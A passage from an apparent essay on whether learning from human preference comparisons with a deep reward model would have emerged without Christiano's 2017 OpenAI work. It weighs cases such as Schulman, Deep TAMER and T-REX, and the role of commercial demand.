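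Schulman is a poor example for a different reason. He worked at OpenAI, so his case could show at most that OpenAI would have developed the method without Christiano. The people most likely to have taken the first authors' place in 2017 were also colleagues who had heard about the project or shared their interest in safety.

Christiano's argument also depends on commercial demand, and there was hardly any in 2017, when nobody was selling agents that played Atari. If other groups would have taken up the method only when it became profitable, they might have waited several years, until companies wanted to turn language models into products. So the first group could have brought the method forward by years even if Christiano is right that it was bound to come.

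A cruder substitute was possible here too. Several groups were teaching agents without a score in 2017, and Deep TAMER did so on one Atari game with simple approval and disapproval. Agents were clearly already learning from human feedback in some form, but it is much less certain that they would soon have learned from comparisons combined with a deep reward model.

Christiano's recollections also suggest that difficulty was not the main thing holding other groups back. He had written about the subject since 2015 but took up the project after joining OpenAI full-time in 2017, and the paper was out by that June. A small team at a well-equipped lab could therefore do the work in about half a year once it had decided to. T-REX took almost four times as long to appear, even though the finished paper was already public. Even within OpenAI, the use of human comparisons was not settled from the start.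 Christiano had considered using only synthetic ones, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to start with people.
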